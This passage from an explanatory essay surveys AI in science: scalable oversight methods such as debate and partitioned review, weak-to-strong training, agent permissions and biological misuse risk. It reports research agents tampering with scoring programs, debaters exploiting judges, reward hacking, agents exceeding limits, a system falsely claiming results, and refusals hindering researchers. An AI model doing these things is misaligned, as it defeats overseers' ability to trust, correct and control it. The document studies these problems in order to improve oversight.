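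AI can also help experts work outside their own specialty. Woit's *AI and Chiral Fermions* describes a 123-page preprint by the particle theorist Nathaniel Craig, who was visiting OpenAI. Craig chose a problem in lattice gauge theory, a subject Woit believes Craig had never published on. Craig proposed the strategy, and GPT-6 Astra led the final proof. The model gave him access to expertise he lacked, so he needed outside experts and Lean to help check the result.

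### Fewer methods or more topics?

Jimenez and colleagues expect science to become less varied if many groups consult the same models. If ten laboratories each choose one of ten methods at random, they will try between six and seven different methods on average. If eight of them instead use the method that one model recommends, the ten will try at most three. The problem could get worse if funders also use AI to assess proposals, because it may favour those that resemble past work.

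This claim rests on reasoning rather than measurement, and the evidence from single systems is mixed. Later FARS papers increasingly covered topics that its earlier papers had barely touched, but the materials science system described earlier eventually stopped reaching new areas. Neither result shows what happens when thousands of scientists use the same model. Researchers could study this by comparing the range of topics and methods in groups that adopted AI early with that in similar groups that adopted it later.

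### When human help becomes harmful

Scientists who keep their skills must still decide when to overrule a machine. King takes a warning from chess, where people who team up with computers can make the team worse as the programs improve. The same could happen in science. Suppose a machine is right about 95% of yes-or-no questions, a scientist is right about 80%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 23 questions out of 100, and the machine will be right on 19 of those. If the scientist always has the final say, the team's accuracy falls from 95% to 80%.

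The scientist's opinion is still valuable if the team treats a disagreement as a reason to investigate. If the team ran a decisive test on each of the 23 disputed questions, it would catch four of the machine's five mistakes and raise accuracy to 99%. But the scientist has to answer before seeing the machine's answer, because someone who merely agrees with it won't catch any mistakes.

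## Oversight of the systems and misuse of combined expertise

A scientist can usefully challenge an AI system only on subjects the scientist knows. If the system designs a drug trial that draws on genetics, chemistry, statistics and computer simulation, a geneticist can judge the genetics but must take the rest on trust. Speed adds to the problem. If a team of agents makes 10,000 decisions in a day, a person spending one minute on each would need about 167 hours to review them, or about a month of full-time work.

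Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people judge work they could not produce or fully check themselves. The main proposals are to divide review among specialists, give reviewers AI assistance, have models argue with each other, and train strong models with weaker supervisors. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production, so nearly all the evidence comes from experiments.

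### Dividing the review among specialists

A specialist who doesn't know the right answer can often rule out a wrong one. A cardiologist, for example, may be sure that a patient has no heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use this to test AI systems on multiple-choice questions that no single expert can answer. Each of the *K* options belongs to a different specialist, and the method works as follows:

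1. For each question, the testers pick an option at random and ask its specialist whether it is correct.
2. If the specialist says yes, they have the right answer. If not, they record the option as wrong.
3. Among the questions with a ruled-out option, they count the share *q* in which the AI system avoided that option.
4. They estimate the system's accuracy as (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

With four options, a system that guesses at random avoids the ruled-out option 75% of the time. The formula then gives 3 × 0.75 − 2 = 25%, which is the accuracy expected from random guessing. A system that avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 70%.

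Ruling out an option provides less information than giving the right answer, so the testers need more questions. If the system's accuracy is 70%, matching the precision of 100 questions marked with the right answer takes about 386 questions with four options each, or about 2,671 with 20. The number of questions needed therefore rises with the number of fields involved.

Yin and colleagues tried the method on finance and medical questions and used it to improve AI agents. But research rarely comes as a list of options that each belong to one specialist's field. Specialists can also miss errors that involve two fields. A statistician may approve a test that requires independent samples, while a biologist approves the samples without knowing about that requirement. With five specialists, each from a different field, there are ten pairs of fields in which such an error could arise.

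### Giving reviewers an AI adviser

An AI adviser could explain the unfamiliar parts of a result and point out possible errors. Stronger models are better critics, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that their own work is also harder to criticise. Advisers may therefore improve without keeping pace with the systems they help to check.

An AI adviser can also mislead. Researchers study this with a setup called consultancy, in which a model argues for an answer the experimenters chose and a judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges do worse with an adviser that has to defend the wrong answer half the time than with two models debating each other. Human judges often went wrong because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. This is a harsh test, since a real adviser would usually try to be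 right, but reviewers most need protection when the adviser is wrong.

The same paper analyses another approach, in which the reviewer carries out a series of checks. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the reviewer carries one out incorrectly. If these rates are 30% and 10%, a false claim survives one check at most 40% of the time, and five independent checks only about 1% of the time. But if a single failed check is enough for rejection, the reviewer's mistakes could also cause up to 41% of true claims to be rejected.

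King cites an analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. This shortfall was especially common when the task was to make a decision, as a reviewer must.

### Debate between models

In a debate, two models defend opposing answers and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. This is meant to let an honest debater lead the judge to the flaw in a false argument. Suppose one model states a false total for 1,024 measurements. Its opponent asks for the totals of the two halves, then challenges a half whose total is wrong. After ten rounds of this, they disagree about a single measurement, and the judge only has to check ten additions and look up one number.

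In theory, this method can reach very hard problems. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that a judge can certify answers to any problem in a class called PSPACE if the number of rounds can grow with the size of the problem. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But the paper argues that research on oversight should focus on learning. A proof that a winning honest argument exists doesn't show that models will learn to find it. A dishonest debater might also produce an argument so long that neither side can find the error.

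Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on scientific and technical subjects unfamiliar to most people. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, each in three turns of up to 100 words. Human judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

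The improvement is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started about ten points below the adviser group, which left it more room to improve. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. Their best result with human judges came from a weighted vote, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

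Weaker AI models were less dependable as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to about 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Adding more AI judges did not reliably help. In panels of similar judges, those in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that most favourable results for debate come from experiments in which the judge could not see the source material. A real reviewer can usually open the data. The paper proposes that the models find the source of their disagreement and settle it themselves, so that the judge only has to verify their conclusion instead of weighing two sophisticated arguments. The paper acknowledges that this method is as vulnerable as debate to a dishonest model.

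### Training by weaker supervisors

A strong model may already have the knowledge a task requires. If so, it might learn what the task is from a weaker supervisor's labels without learning the supervisor's mistakes. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation. They measure it by comparing the supervisor's score with the score the strong model would get after training on correct labels, and calculating how much of that gap the strong model recovers when it trains on the supervisor's labels instead. Suppose the supervisor scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% with correct labels. If the strong model scores 72% with the supervisor's labels, it has recovered 12 of the 20 points, or 60% of the gap.

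In a 2023 experiment at OpenAI, Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, the resulting model typically performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. This was clearly better than its supervisor, though the weak labels did reduce its performance. Measuring this performance requires correct answers, so researchers can only confirm success on tasks where they could have trained the model on those answers instead.

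Debate is another way to train a strong model with a weak judge. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which debate training improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies and a judge decides. As its title indicates, the models exploited their rewards less than under ordinary training with AI feedback, so debate seems to reduce such exploitation without eliminating it.

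Supervisors can also reward individual steps instead of final answers. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), this has worked in mathematics, where people or computers can often check each step, but open-ended work often has no labels for individual steps. It is also too early, according to the paper, to rank the oversight methods for real agents. Engels and colleagues studied oversight in four games in 2025. Debate did best at a given gap in ability between supervisor and system, but every method became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger.

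### A scientist that does not act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, proposes avoiding part of the problem by building a "Scientist AI" that is not an agent. It would have no goals of its own, and therefore no reason to deceive anyone. One of its two components would produce theories that explain the available data. The other would use those theories to answer questions and would state how uncertain each answer is. For example, it might answer that a compound has a 30% probability of being poisonous.

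Such a system could also supervise agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, and a separate program would block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit set by people.

The main objection to an AI that only gives advice is that users will turn it into an agent. A short program could query the AI for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action, feed back the result and repeat. Companies would have a strong incentive to do this, because an agent that finishes a project is worth more to them than an adviser that describes how to do it. Self-driving laboratories already automate much of this loop.

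The proposal could still be useful despite this objection, because a person would have to supply the goal and the program could check every action against the limit on harm. But the safety of a Scientist AI would depend partly on what people connect it to, and its honest answers can also help someone with bad intentions.

### Good scores without good research

An agent can earn a high score without doing what people wanted. Dharna and colleagues imagine that a household robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter might hide things under tables or in the wrong cupboards. Research agents have similarly exploited their scoring systems. In June 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that models given AI research tasks sometimes tampered with the programs that timed or scored their work.

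A reviewer may find this hard to detect, because cheating and a breakthrough can both produce an unexpectedly good result. Laboratories can reduce the risk by denying the agent access to the scoring program and repeating the evaluation with tests the agent has never seen. For physical experiments, King wants independent evidence that each step took place. For example, a reading from a balance is better evidence that a robot dispensed a liquid than a log of its commands. Such evidence would have exposed URSA's false claim to have made alloys.

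Jimenez and colleagues point to demonstrations in which AI agents exceeded their intended limits, and argue that loosely worded instructions are an inadequate safeguard. They want explicit limits on what an agent may do in a laboratory, records of its actions, and points at which a person must intervene.

### What an agent may decide

DeBardeleben suggests dividing an agent's actions into those that are advisory, those that need approval and those it may perform freely. The table shows one way to apply this division in a laboratory, combined with King's advice on hazardous work.

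| Action | Authority |
|---|---|
| Proposing a hypothesis or drafting an experiment | Advisory |
| Running a simulation or a low-risk standard test | Free within fixed limits, with a full record |
| Reserving scarce instrument time or changing an experimental control | Needs approval |
| Taking a hazardous or irreversible step | Needs explicit human approval and physical safeguards that the AI cannot override |

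DeBardeleben would also separate permission to run an experiment from permission to accept its result as evidence. An agent could then do routine work without putting unreviewed claims into the scientific record.

King argues that laboratories should give a system more freedom only after it has proved reliable with less. Its record must also come from similar work, because skill at analysing papers is no evidence that it can run a chemical laboratory safely. After 300 independent runs without a failure, a laboratory could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 1%. But at 1,000 runs a day, a 1% rate would mean ten failures a day. This might be acceptable if each failure wasted a little solvent, but not if one could start a fire.

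Approving actions one at a time can also miss dangers, because two steps that are safe separately may be dangerous in sequence. King therefore wants emergency stops and other safety equipment to work independently of the AI.

Speed also makes oversight harder. DeBardeleben cites a warning by Mitchell and colleagues that a fast stream of actions can overload people until they routinely approve everything. He wants controls outside the agent that can pause its work at machine speed, and a system to select the decisions that need human judgment. If it selected 1% of the 10,000 decisions in the earlier example, review would take 100 minutes instead of 167 hours. But a system that doesn't detect its own mistake won't flag it, so people would also need to check a random sample of the rest.

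People and institutions remain responsible for whatever the agent does. An AI system cannot compensate an injured technician, lose a professional licence or go to prison. DeBardeleben adds that good training may shape the system's behaviour, but its own future does not depend on how it behaves. He therefore wants a named institutional owner for every consequential action, even if no person chose each step leading to it.

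King assigns responsibility according to who controlled the action, who could have foreseen the danger, who could have prevented it and who had a formal duty to do so. It would be unfair to put all the blame on whoever took the final step. A developer that concealed a known fault in its model, for example, would bear much of the responsibility. King wants each institution to decide, before it uses a system, who may authorise, monitor and stop experiments, verify the conclusions and investigate failures. A human approver also needs enough time, information and expertise to refuse.

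### One person with the knowledge of a team

These rules assume that the people in charge mean well. Amodei argues that society has had some protection from people who don't, because mass destruction requires both motive and ability. People with the training to make a biological weapon usually have careers and a lot to lose, while most people who want to kill at random lack the training. AI could remove this protection by giving anyone the expertise.

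Breadth matters because a harmful project may require several kinds of expertise. Suppose a project has five essential parts, and a specialist has an 80% chance of completing the part in their own field. A team of five specialists would succeed about 33% of the time. One specialist working alone, with a 20% chance on each of the other four parts, would succeed about 0.1% of the time. If AI raised those four chances to 60%, the specialist would succeed about 10% of the time. If AI helped with only two of the four, because the others required practical skill, the success rate would be about 1%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the added risk depends on whether AI can help with every part.

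King thinks the distinctive danger is that one automated system could combine knowledge, planning, purchasing and laboratory work. Amodei also worries that AI could speed up the creation of new hazards such as "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules, which existing life might be unable to break down. Scientists warned about mirror life in a 2024 report, in which they considered mirror bacteria plausible within one to a few decades. Amodei thinks an AI far more capable than today's might shorten that time.

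Amodei disputes sceptics' earlier claim that AI added nothing to what people could find with a search engine. He argues that published information leaves out much of the practical knowledge, and that a model can help someone through problems as they arise. He takes more seriously the objection that people who want to cause mass death may lack the patience for a project lasting months, even with help. But he notes that some terrorists have spent years on an attack, and that a single success could kill millions.

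The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), by Götting and colleagues, supports the claim that models have practical knowledge. It contains 322 questions about problems that arise in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts on the questions chosen for them. Compared with these experts, AI was already superhuman in 2025 at answering written questions about this kind of troubleshooting.

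A model that answers questions correctly may still not help a beginner in the laboratory. In a trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of biological laboratory tasks with or without AI models from 2025. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core series, compared with five of the 76 who had just the internet (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but not by enough to rule out chance.

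This trial is the most direct evidence of the effect on novices, and it counts against the idea that the models of 2025 could turn a beginner into a virologist. But so few participants succeeded that the result is also compatible with AI doubling the completion rate. The trial also didn't test the situation that matters most for combined expertise, where a skilled biologist gets help with everything outside their specialty. Newer models may also be more useful. A larger trial that included trained scientists would be much more informative.

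Developers have to decide what to do before such evidence arrives. They use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger protections. According to Amodei, Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that its models might double or triple the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The company therefore released Claude Opus 4 and several later models under stricter protections. In January 2026, he wrote that models were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not in biology, through the whole process of producing a biological weapon.

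That is a company's judgment about its own products, and the essay does not give the success rates behind it. Those rates matter because tripling a 5% chance is far more serious than tripling a one-in-a-million chance. The finding is a good reason to take precautions, but it doesn't help much in estimating how many attacks will happen.

The precautions include programs that detect and block dangerous answers, which Amodei says add close to 5% to the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. He worries that competitors could save money by removing theirs. Companies that make DNA to order could also stop an attack, but in one study 36 of 38 suppliers filled a test order that should have raised concern. No single safeguard is enough, so King recommends several independent ones, including checks on suppliers and human approval of high-risk experiments.

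### Who owns the systems

Restricting dangerous knowledge also gives power to those who control access to it. The Economist notes that AI companies sell their services to accountants and newspapers without entering those businesses, but have begun to do science themselves. Their leaders say they care about discovery. Science can also be a source of income, and Isomorphic Labs, a Google DeepMind spin-off, has 17 potential drugs in development. According to The Economist, the main motive is probably that scientific work helps the companies improve their models.

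This means the companies both supply and compete with their scientific customers. A researcher who asks a model for help may reveal an unpublished idea to a company that could announce the result first. The disputes over the Navier–Stokes equations and Anthropic's enzyme system both involve accusations of this kind, which the companies deny. Outsiders cannot settle these disputes without access to the companies' records and training data.

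Ownership also affects which questions get answered. Companies may prefer profitable drugs to neglected diseases, and governments may favour military research. King fears a "scientific aristocracy" of a few companies, states and universities. He also warns that a rich organisation could use AI to screen and patent huge numbers of molecules or processes, obstructing everyone else's research. But with access to the same technology, a scientist at a small university could have expertise that once required a large team.

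The case for open access therefore rests partly on fairness and partly on reliability. Independent scientists can test a system and reproduce its results more easily if they have the model, data and methods. They can also look for dangers that its owner has missed or would rather not publicise. Public health researchers need many of the same abilities as an attacker, so blocking whole subjects could weaken defences against disease.

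The case for restricted access is strongest where one misuse could do enormous harm. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone with suitable computers can run it and try to remove its safeguards, and the company cannot recall the copies. But restrictions also hinder honest researchers, as Claude Fable 5's refusals on DISCERN showed.

King proposes "responsible openness", which would make most scientific resources widely available and limit the most dangerous capabilities to verified users with legitimate purposes. This is easier with specialised models, because a developer could publish a weather model and restrict one that designs viruses. Publishing a general model's parameters to help geologists also makes them available to everyone interested in virology.

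Publicly funded computing centres could widen access without publishing the parameters. King would treat computing power and automated laboratories as shared facilities, like telescopes, and scientists could apply to use them. Governments would have to pay for this, and someone would still have to decide which applications to accept. But a public body could publish its criteria and hear appeals, whereas a scientist refused by a private company may have nowhere else to go.
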